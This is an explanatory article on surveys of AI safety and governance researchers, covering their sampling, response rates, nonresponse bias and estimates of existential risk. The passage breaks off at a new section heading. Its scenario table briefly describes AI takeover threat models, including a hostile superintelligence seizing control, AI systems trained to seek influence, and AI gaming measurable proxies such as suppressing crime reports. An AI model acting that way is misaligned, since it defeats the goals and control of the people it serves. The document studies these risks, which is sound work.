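# Surveys of AI safety and alignment researchers

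## Who is being surveyed, and what a small sample can show

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and overlaps with AI governance, which is research and practice on the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Since 2020, academics, nonprofits and companies have run a handful of surveys of the people who do this work. Some questions concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Others concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what humans can do, or which research most deserves funding. Several surveyors have also asked respondents about their age, gender, training, country and politics.

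Most of these surveys have only dozens of respondents, and no complete list of researchers in the field exists. So a figure such as "a quarter of alignment researchers agree" means little until a reader knows who was asked, who answered, and how those who didn't answer might differ from those who did.

### Why safety researchers get surveys of their own

Far larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its latest results, from 2024. Its 2023 survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), analyses 4,260 answers from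 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. Few of the researchers in these surveys have thought at length about long-term risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. When the UCL survey asked respondents for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many experts with strong machine-learning skills had had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

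Safety researchers have thought about the subject, so a surveyor can ask them detailed questions, such as which of several routes to catastrophe is most likely. But they also chose the field partly because of what they already believed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* noted that respondents to the 2020 risk-scenario survey were already concerned about AI and had built careers on that concern. A high average estimate of risk in such a group therefore partly reflects who chooses to join it.

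In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and the survey does not show which. AI researchers in general are not neutral either. Joshua Blake, commenting on the 2023 results, pointed out that people become AI researchers partly because they find AI promising.

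Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, and 4.75%, about twelve times as high, among 15 specialists in existential risk. With only 15 specialists, the 95% confidence interval around their median was wide, from 1.9% to 14%.

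### Populations, lists and answers

The *target population* of a survey is the group that the surveyor wants to draw conclusions about, such as "people who do technical alignment research". The *sampling frame* is the list or channel through which the surveyor reaches them. The two rarely match, and people outside the frame have no chance to answer, however many reminders the surveyor sends. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from the people who wrote 43,325 papers, which brought in social scientists who study AI as well as engineers who build it. AI Impacts built its frame from six publication venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that this choice left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

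The *response rate* is the number of completed answers divided by the number of people invited. Published rates can depend on which responses are counted, as the UCL survey shows. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it, and analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of surveys started. Counting completed surveys gives 5.3%, and counting analysed ones gives 4.3%, close to the 4% that AI Impacts' *FAQ* quotes when comparing the UCL work with AI Impacts' own.

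Surveyors usually find safety researchers in one of two ways. In a *purposive sample*, they pick respondents for their expertise. They can compute a response rate because they know whom they asked, but the results depend on whom they consider an expert. In an *open-link sample*, they post a form publicly and anyone who sees it may answer, as in the 2024 survey by the company AE Studio. They can't compute a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link and didn't answer.

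A self-selected sample can produce startling numbers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard University estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% bin, while the median among AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. The altered wording, the use of bins and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but the paper also names self-selection as a likely cause.

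### An invented survey, worked through

Suppose a field has 400 people. A surveyor picks 100 of them at random and invites them to answer one yes-or-no question. Forty answer, and 10 of them say yes. The response rate is 40/100, or 40%, and the share of yes answers is 10/40, or 25%.

Chance alone makes that 25% uncertain, since another draw would have brought in other people. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: it is the range of values compatible with the sample if it had been drawn at random. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it behaves better in small samples than the usual textbook formula. (With no yes answers at all out of 40, the textbook interval shrinks to exactly zero, while Wilson's runs up to about 9%.) For a share $\hat p$ among $k$ answers it is

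$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2k}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{k}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Putting in $\hat p=0.25$ and $k=40$ gives 0.272 ± 0.130, so the interval runs from about 14% to 40%. A surveyor who repeated the whole exercise many times, with truly random samples, would find that about 95% of such intervals contained the true share.

The formula uses only the share of yes answers and the number of answers, so 40 answers from 40 invitations would give the same interval as 40 answers from 4,000. The calculation treats the 40 respondents as a random draw from the field, but they are not one, because the surveyor drew 100 people at random and 60 of them chose, for their own reasons, not to answer.

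The error that this can cause is *nonresponse bias*. Let $n$ be the number invited and $m$ the number who stay silent. Write $\bar y_r$ for the average among respondents, $\bar y_m$ for the average that the nonrespondents would have given, and $\bar y$ for the average among everyone invited. Since $\bar y$ is just the other two averages weighted by the size of each group, a line of algebra gives

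$$\bar y_r-\bar y=\frac{m}{n}\,(\bar y_r-\bar y_m)$$

The bias equals the nonresponding share times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. In the example the nonresponding share is 0.6. If 10% of the silent people would have said yes, the bias is 0.6 × (25 − 10) = 9 percentage points, and the true share among the invited is 16%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Silent people who would have said yes | True share among the 100 invited | Error in the reported 25% |
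|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 10% | 15 points too high |
| 6 of 60 | 16% | 9 points too high |
| 15 of 60 | 25% | none |
| 30 of 60 | 40% | 15 points too low |
| 60 of 60 | 70% | 45 points too low |

The top and bottom rows are the *worst-case bounds*, 10% and 70%, which assume nothing about the people who didn't respond. The 60-point gap between them is the share who didn't respond, so it would be the same whatever the 40 respondents had said. To narrow it to 20 points, the surveyor would need 80 answers from the 100 people invited. The bounds also apply only to those 100. If the surveyor had picked them by hand instead of at random, the calculation could assume nothing about the other 300 people in the field, and the bounds for the whole field would run from 2.5% to 92.5%.

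A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the worst-case bounds. If every number in the example were 40 times larger, so that 1,600 people answered out of 4,000, the Wilson interval would tighten to between 23% and 27%, but the worst-case bounds would stay at 10% and 70%. In the real 2023 survey of AI authors, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. About 2,700 people answered that question, so sampling error is roughly two points either way. But only 15% of those contacted took part, so the worst-case bounds run from about 6% to 91%.

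### How much bias is plausible

Nobody believes the extremes of those bounds. It is hard to find a position between them and the assumption of no bias, but the argument over the 2023 survey offers a way to do it.

In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one commenter argued that a 15% response rate made the results nearly unusable, and noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how large the bias could be. If researchers who worry about AI risk were three times as likely to answer as those who don't, a reported 40% would correspond to a true figure of about 20%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large for a survey presented as being about AI progress. The largest differences between demographic groups in that survey were around 1.5-fold, and a difference of that size would put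 the true figure between 30% and 50%.

The same reasoning works on the invented survey, where 10 people answered yes and 30 answered no, giving odds of 1 to 3. If people who would say yes were 1.5 times as likely to respond as people who would say no, the odds among everyone invited would be 1 to 4.5, or 18% yes. If people who would say no were 1.5 times as likely to respond, the odds would be 1 to 2, or 33%. A range of 18% to 33% is much more useful than 10% to 70%, though it depends on a judgement about the factor of 1.5. If people who would say yes were three times as likely to respond, the result would be the lower bound of 10%, with all ten of them responding and only 30 of the other 90.

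A response rate therefore gives only one of the two terms in the formula. The other depends on why people do not respond. Scientific American spoke to two researchers who were invited to the 2023 survey and did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his are linked to views about the subject, so they bias the results directly. Mitchell does not reply to strangers who email asking for more work. That habit biases the results only if busy people hold different opinions from people with more time, though Mitchell suspects that it tilts samples towards junior researchers.

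AI Impacts could check for bias in ways that surveyors of safety researchers mostly cannot. It kept the invitation vague, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on the topic. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit over the questions on extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so enthusiasts for the topic could not have produced that figure. This last check would be hard to run on safety researchers, since almost none of them have given the matter so little thought. An invitation that addresses people as safety researchers also gives away the topic.

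### What specialists think, and who they are

Surveyors use these samples to learn what specialists think and who they are, including how many are women, students, or residents of the United States. A sample that is good enough for learning opinions can still be useless for describing the field's membership.

The 100 people invited in the earlier example might be 50 students and 50 senior researchers. Students have more time, so 28 of them answer, compared with 12 senior researchers. A quarter of each group says yes (7 students and 3 senior researchers), which gives the 10 yes answers. If the people in each group who didn't answer think like those who did, the reported 25% is exactly right. But students make up 70% of the sample and only 50% of those invited. The bias formula applies to the student share as it does to any other average. Of the 60 people who didn't answer, 22 (37%) are students,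 so the bias is 0.6 × (70 − 37), or about 20 points.

Some findings about opinions hold even when the sample is unrepresentative. Whatever the response rate, ten yes answers show that at least ten people in the field hold a view, which refutes a claim that nobody does. Comparisons between questions also tend to remain valid, as Christiano noted of the 2023 survey. If the sample leans the same way on two questions, much of the error cancels out when a reader compares support for the two. And if students and senior researchers disagree, the surveyor can correct for the surplus of students by giving each senior researcher's answer more weight.

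But that correction requires knowing from another source that half the field is senior. A surveyor trying to find the share of senior researchers doesn't have that figure. The share in the sample depends on whom the survey reached and who had time to answer. For example, a public link on a forum popular with students will bring in students.

AI Impacts had the names of the people it invited to its 2023 survey, so it could look up details of many who never answered. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate. They made up around 10% of the researchers contacted, but would have been nearer 7% in a simple count of respondents. AI Impacts argues that this does little to distort the survey's findings on opinion, because the group is small. However, using the same sample to estimate women's share of AI researchers would have given a figure about a third too low. A surveyor who uses an open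 link has no list of the people who didn't respond, and so cannot find out how large the error is.

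## The first two surveys of risk views, 2020 and 2021

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. In June 2021 the three published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. A week earlier Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment, had posted *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, with 44 people's answers to two questions.

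The two surveys reached some of the same organisations less than a year apart, yet their results are hard to reconcile. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Bensinger asked about a narrower set of catastrophes, which ought to be less likely, but one of his two medians was 30%.

### Whom Carlier and colleagues asked

By 2020 there were several competing accounts of how AI could destroy humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios. Critics had since attacked these, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Carlier and colleagues wanted to know which accounts researchers believed, partly to help people decide which to study in more depth.

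Their sample was purposive, aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. They wrote to people at university research centres (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila in Montreal). They also contacted MIRI, AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Partnership on AI, the funder Open Philanthropy, and some independent researchers whom these groups recommended. They did not include OpenAI or DeepMind, which both had safety teams.

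The 56% response rate is high compared with the 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But 60 of the 135 people invited did not respond, and the surveyors chose which prominent people to invite.

Before launch, the surveyors held about ten calls in which a tester filled in the form while thinking aloud. The testers often contradicted one another, and several times the surveyors made a change that one tester had proposed, only for the next to ask for the old version back. The disagreement was over whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, a problem that remained in the final form.

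### Overall risk, and five routes to it

Carlier and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either intelligent life from Earth dying out too early or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". They counted such a catastrophe as "due to AI" if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise".

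Respondents first estimated how likely this was. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the median estimates were about 10% at any time and 5% within 50 years, and the means were 23% and 12%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The surveyors also asked respondents to imagine that AI safety and governance got no further money or work from people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationality, the overlapping movements from which much of the field grew. The median then rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. If the same people answered both questions, the difference between the means, about nine percentage points, is the average benefit they credited to that work, which for many of them included their own careers.

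The main part of the questionnaire took the catastrophe as given. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and estimated the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world, and the future contains very little of what people value |
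| Part 2 of "What failure looks like" | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once these are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Part 1 of "What failure looks like" | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and the war causes the catastrophe |
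| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other scenarios | Anything else |

The first scenario takes its name from Bostrom's 2014 book. Carlier and colleagues later thought the label was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes two kinds of failure, and its first part covers the slower one. For example, an AI told to reduce crime might make crimes harder to report, because it can measure the number of reports but not the crime itself.

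The answers are conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could give the same answers. Calculating the absolute risk from war, for example, requires multiplying each respondent's overall estimate by their figure for war.

### Six similar medians

The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios".

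The six medians add up to no more than 82.5%. This is possible because medians need not sum to 100%, even when each respondent's answers do. Suppose three researchers divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. Every scenario then has the answers 80%, 10% and 10%, so every median is 10% and the medians sum to 30%. The means are 33.3% each and sum to 100%.

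In the real survey, the means sum to slightly more than 100%. This could be because each mean may come from a different set of people, since the surveyors asked respondents not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents may also have counted some catastrophes under two headings.

The same property of medians explains a result that looks inconsistent with the others. Three of the scenarios ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like") involve misaligned AI. Their medians sum to at most 37.5%, but when Carlier and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three and took the median of those totals, they got 50%. Respondents who gave one misalignment scenario a low probability often gave another a high one. So the typical respondent thought misaligned AI was about as likely to be the cause as everything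 else combined, although most discussion in the field at the time concerned misalignment.

### How much did they disagree?

Although the medians were similar, most researchers did not think all the scenarios were about equally likely. About 96% of respondents put at least one scenario at 10% or less, 89% put at least two that low, and 64% put at least three that low. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

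Carlier and colleagues measured the spread with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the individual answers and their mean. It lay between 9 and 18 percentage points across the six options, and was 13 points for "Superintelligence". For comparison, they imagined respondents split into six equal and completely polarised camps, each putting 100% on its own option and nothing on the others. For any one option, a sixth of the respondents answer 100% and the rest answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The first group is 83.3 points from the mean and the others are 16.7 points from it, which gives

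$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 83.3+\tfrac{5}{6}\times 16.7\approx 27.8$$

or the roughly 28% that the surveyors quote. With $k$ camps instead of six, the formula is $2(k-1)/k^2$.

The spread for "Superintelligence" is a little under half that of the polarised camps. Another comparison is with pure chance. Suppose each respondent divides 100% among the six options at random, with every possible division equally likely. The chance that a given option gets more than a share $x$ is then $(1-x)^5$, and the rest follows:

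| | Real answers for "Superintelligence" | Random divisions | Six polarised camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15–18% | 17% | 17% |
| Median | 10–12.5% | 13% | 0% |
| Middle half of answers | 5% to 20% | 6% to 24% | all 0% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 13 points | 11 points | 28 points |

The real answers closely resemble the random ones. The researchers may still have had considered but different views, which could produce the same spread. Surveyors could check by asking the same people again some weeks later, but Carlier and colleagues published no such retest.

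Respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a seven-point scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"). Astral Codex Ten describes a slight tendency for policy people to worry more about war and misuse and for technical people to worry more about alignment failures, and puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%.

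Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke posted the correlations in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. He found only weak correlations, but added that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones. The data therefore show little sign of two or three schools of thought, though with 75 respondents and gaps in their answers, a moderate correlation would be easy to miss.

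### The decline of the "Superintelligence" scenario

In the survey's clearest finding about change over time, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Carlier and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Respondents may have stopped believing that an AI could improve so suddenly, or they may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first. Almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in roughly the previous four years, and many respondents would have had few others to consider when they entered the field. The figure also depends on respondents remembering their earlier estimates.

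If all 75 respondents answered this question, 69% is 52 people. The worst-case bounds for the 135 people invited are then

$$\frac{52}{135}\approx 39\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{52+60}{135}\approx 83\%$$

If people who had lowered their estimate were 1.5 times as likely to answer as people who had not, the true share would be 60%. It would fall to half only if they were about 2.3 times as likely to answer. A gap that large seems unlikely, since the questionnaire was about AI risk in general and a longstanding believer in "Superintelligence" had as much reason to fill it in as a doubter. The finding probably holds for the people on the list, but it may not hold for researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind, who were not asked.

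### Objections to the 2020 survey

The most damaging criticism concerns the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI". A commenter on the survey's LessWrong post pointed out that the definition technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if one had been built. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. They guessed that few participants had thought of them, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

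Another commenter objected to grouping disasters from too much AI with disasters from too little, because the remedies are opposite. A reader who learned that one or the other was likely would not know whether to fund AI research or try to stop it. The surveyors replied that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that their survey was meant to find out what people expected to go wrong, while other surveys could ask about remedies. This defends the definition but doesn't help readers interpret the answers. The "War" scenario required that developments in AI had made the war worse, so respondents who counted the 2050 example would have had to put it under "other scenarios". This could be one reason why "other" had the highest median.

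Several respondents also noted that the scenarios overlapped. For example, a war could start because AI systems were already pursuing the wrong goals. In a 2023 comment on the survey's EA Forum post, Maxime Riché tried to derive research priorities from the numbers. He matched each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely, and concluded that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were so uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks at once. Riché replied that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several kinds of work, and that misalignment didn't seem to overlap much with war or misuse. His point about uncertainty is reasonable, but only if respondents understood the categories in the same way,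 and Clarke suspected that they had not.

Clarke came to think the form asked for too many exact probabilities about loosely defined things. When respondents interpret a question differently, the surveyors may never find out, and they average the answers as if everyone had meant the same thing. Some readers of the full results found the two free-form questions the most interesting part. The surveyors had also hoped to report which arguments motivated people to work in the field, but gave this up because respondents disputed or misunderstood the survey's distinction between "general" and "specific" arguments. They had not registered their hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance, and they rewrote their conclusions after readers told them the first version was flawed.

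Outsiders can't redo the analysis because the three surveyors had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw answers. Carlier and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of the results and offered the longer version to people who wrote to them and explained why they wanted it. They advised readers to treat the findings cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many.

The field has been slow to act on their main recommendation, to work out the competing scenarios in more detail. A Center on Long-Term Risk report on AI misuse describes versions of every scenario that respondents raised in a survey by Clarke and colleagues, apparently this one. But in 2026 the field still lacked a consolidated overview of the published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, according to the organisers of *Solving the Right Problem*. That project, by Existential Risk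 Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, set out that year to review those accounts.

### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger's survey grew out of an argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. While criticising an analysis that gave some AI risks a low probability, he had quoted his own 2017 prediction about what safety researchers believed. He ran the survey to find out whether that prediction was right.

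In both questions, he asked for the probability that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ..." because of a given cause. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second.

According to a note, the first question compared the real future with the future of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on technical safety. Bensinger's example was ten thousand top researchers working together as emulated brains running on computers, for 200 years of subjective time, well before anyone built AGI. A respondent who thought that even this effort might fail could therefore give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 answered lower on the first question,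 nine gave the same answer to both, and five answered higher on the first.

The survey ran from 3 to 26 May 2021. Bensinger sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked a contact at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy to forward it to everyone there who did research on long-term AI topics or had done a lot of it.

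Bensinger could only estimate that "~117" people received the survey. His contact at the Center for Human-Compatible AI gave a number from memory. His contact at the Future of Humanity Institute shared the form widely and thought that five to eight of the recipients might not belong in the count. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in an 85-person Slack channel with a note that only people who fitted the description should answer, and then guessed how many people fitted it. Bensinger reports 44 responses, a rate of about 38%. If the true number of recipients was ten higher or lower, the rate would be 35% or 41%.

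The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to both ran from about 2% to 98%. One respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second.

### A forecast that narrowly failed

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than a 10% probability on a claim close to his first question. To test this, he looked at the 19 respondents who named one of these organisations and said they had done a lot of technical safety, governance or strategy research. Of these, 11 (58%) answered above 10%, including 10 of the 15 (67%) who had done technical work.

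Bensinger said this was far from what he had predicted. He thought views had probably shifted since 2017. But he also thought the result cast doubt on the original claim, and that he should have hedged it more when repeating it.

The anonymised answers he published make the miss look smaller. Five of the eight researchers who did not exceed 10% had answered exactly 10%. Had the threshold been "10% or more", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met it, and the prediction would have come true. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability like this one, so a threshold set at a round number can decide the result. Chance also matters with so few people. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 19 runs from 36% to 77%. Another limit is that 17 of the 44 respondents named no organisation, so their answers could not count for or against the prediction.

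### Did pessimists answer more often?

Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded, and he published two checks. The first compared response rates by when people received the form. The rates were nearly identical, at about 30% for those reached on 3–4 May, 29% on 10 May and 28% on 15–17 May. He left out respondents who gave no affiliation, since he couldn't tell when they had received the form.

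These rates show that having less time to answer made little difference. They don't show whether pessimists were more likely to respond than optimists, since pessimists could have been twice as likely to respond in all three groups. The calculation must also have left out some of the 117 people who received the form, because only 27 respondents, or 23% of 117, named an affiliation.

His second check was whether MIRI, whose staff were known for high estimates of AI risk, was overrepresented among the respondents. MIRI had 17 of the 117 recipients (15%) and five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation (19%), so its people did not seem to have answered at a much higher rate. But another 17 respondents named no organisation, and any number of the twelve remaining MIRI recipients could be among them. MIRI's share of all 44 respondents could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 39%.

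Even so, the five known MIRI respondents affect the overall results less than their answers might suggest. Their median on the second question was 70%, but leaving them out does not change the overall median of 30%. On the first question, leaving them out lowers the overall median from 20% to 15%.

### Why were the estimates so high?

The results surprised people who followed the subject closely. Michael Aird, who kept a public database of existential-risk estimates, had predicted a median of 6% on the first question. When he compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates, they ranked roughly fourth highest, even though most of those estimates came from people at the same organisations.

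The 2020 survey's estimates were lower than the answers to Bensinger's second question, with a median of 10% against 30% and a mean of 23% against 40%. They should have been higher, because the 2020 survey counted misuse and war as well as misalignment. Bensinger, Aird and others, including one of the 2020 surveyors, suggested several explanations in the discussion under Bensinger's post.

One explanation was that pessimists keep quiet in public. Bensinger argued that published estimates would be too low because a researcher who calls a risk large sounds like a crank, while one who calls it small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist. A commenter who had taken the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% where he expected well-regarded colleagues to answer 10%, though he gave his true figures. But Aird pointed out that reluctance to speak publicly can't explain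 why earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, also got lower numbers.

Another was that the two surveys had reached different people. Five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against one of 43 in the 2020 survey. This can explain part of the difference in means, but the published answers suggest that it doesn't explain the difference in medians. Both surveys reached the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. The 16 people who named one of these three in Bensinger's survey had a median of 25% on the second question, well above 10%. (With so few people that median is fragile, since the two middle answers were 15% and 35%.)

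The answer format may also have mattered. In 2020 respondents chose from a list of percentages that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger, who asked for a number instead, noted that such a list may make low answers seem more normal. His form was also much shorter, so it may have attracted busier or less interested people. He thought that the forum argument might have influenced some respondents, as might knowing that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high.

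Readers also questioned the wording. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the people with very high answers had misread the questions and estimated how bad things would be *if* humanity did too little safety research. Another replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did hold such a view. Other readers asked how large a loss "drastically less" meant. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10% of humanity's potential, while the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of it. Bensinger said that if he ran the survey again he might put a number in the question. The 2020 surveyor suggested that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than "drastically less", and that some of the 2020 respondents may have taken it to mean extinction alone.

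Respondents' comments show how much the wording could matter. One who answered 50% to the second question wrote that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, but would have given 38% if the question was meant literally. Each of these changes is as large as the gap between the two surveys' medians. Differences in wording therefore probably explain much of that gap, though nobody has tested this by giving both versions to the same people.

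### What the surveys recorded about the respondents

Neither survey was designed to describe who works in the field. Carlier and colleagues recorded whether respondents did technical or policy work and, if they chose to say, where they worked. The published summary has no figures on age, gender, nationality, training, seniority or politics. It also doesn't break down the 75 respondents by organisation, so readers can't tell whether a third of them worked at one large institute. The 135 invitations are not an estimate of the field's size, because the surveyors were looking for prominent researchers.

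Bensinger's form had two background items. One was an optional space for an affiliation. The other was a pair of boxes to tick, for people who had done "a lot of" technical AI safety research and for those who had done a lot of governance or strategy work on advanced AI. He did not ask about age, gender, country, training or politics. The published answers break down as follows:

| Boxes ticked | Respondents | Median, first question | Median, second question |
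|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research only | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |
| Both | 2 | – | – |
| Neither | 6 | 20% | 28.5% |

The technical researchers' estimates were roughly double those of the governance and strategy researchers, so the overall medians depend on how many of each group took part. Bensinger had at first planned to survey only technical researchers, but later added strategy researchers and Open Philanthropy after Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested it.

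Ten respondents named the Future of Humanity Institute as their organisation, six OpenAI, five MIRI, four Open Philanthropy and two the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Nobody named DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute's contact had deliberately sent the form to a broad group, and three of the institute's ten respondents ticked neither box, so the counts don't show that it had five times as many safety researchers as the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

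## Surveys for funders and practitioners, 2022 and 2023

Surveys in 2022 and 2023 covered what to do about the risk from AI, whereas those in 2020 and 2021 had covered how large the risk was and what form it might take. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, asked which AI governance goals deserved funding. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked what AI companies should do to reduce risk. A small team of volunteers asked alignment researchers what software would help them work faster.

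### A funder in search of goals

Open Philanthropy began making grants in AI governance around 2015 and struggled to find good ones. One reason was doubt about "intermediate goals", which lie between a broad aim such as preventing AI accidents and a specific project. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that the funder did not know whether many of these goals were achievable, or even whether achieving them would be good or bad for society in the long run. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, found little agreement among experienced colleagues on basic questions such as whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. One reader replied that nobody seemed to have taken even the first step of listing the plausible goals.

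Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey that included such a list. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, led by Max Räuker and Michael Aird, ran in October and November 2022. Open Philanthropy has disclosed a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance, but has not said how much of it, if any, paid for the survey.

Räuker and Aird invited 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work motivated by concern for humanity's long-run future. They received 107 responses, a rate of 47%. Both earlier surveys had fewer respondents, but 122 people did not answer this one, so the worst-case bounds on any percentage from it would be 53 points apart.

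The questionnaire had five parts. Respondents described their "theory of victory", which the survey defined as their main high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Respondents then said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest further goals. Finally, they estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

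One critic argued that a survey is the wrong method, and that someone should instead start from the desired outcome and work backwards to the goals that would lead to it. If experts disagree because nobody knows the answer, averaging their guesses will not reveal it. But a survey can show a funder which goals experts disagree about, and some respondents may know of a harm that the funder has missed. A survey can also collect options, and one newcomer to AI governance found the list of goals and the responses valuable mainly because they showed how much there was to do.

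### Results on request

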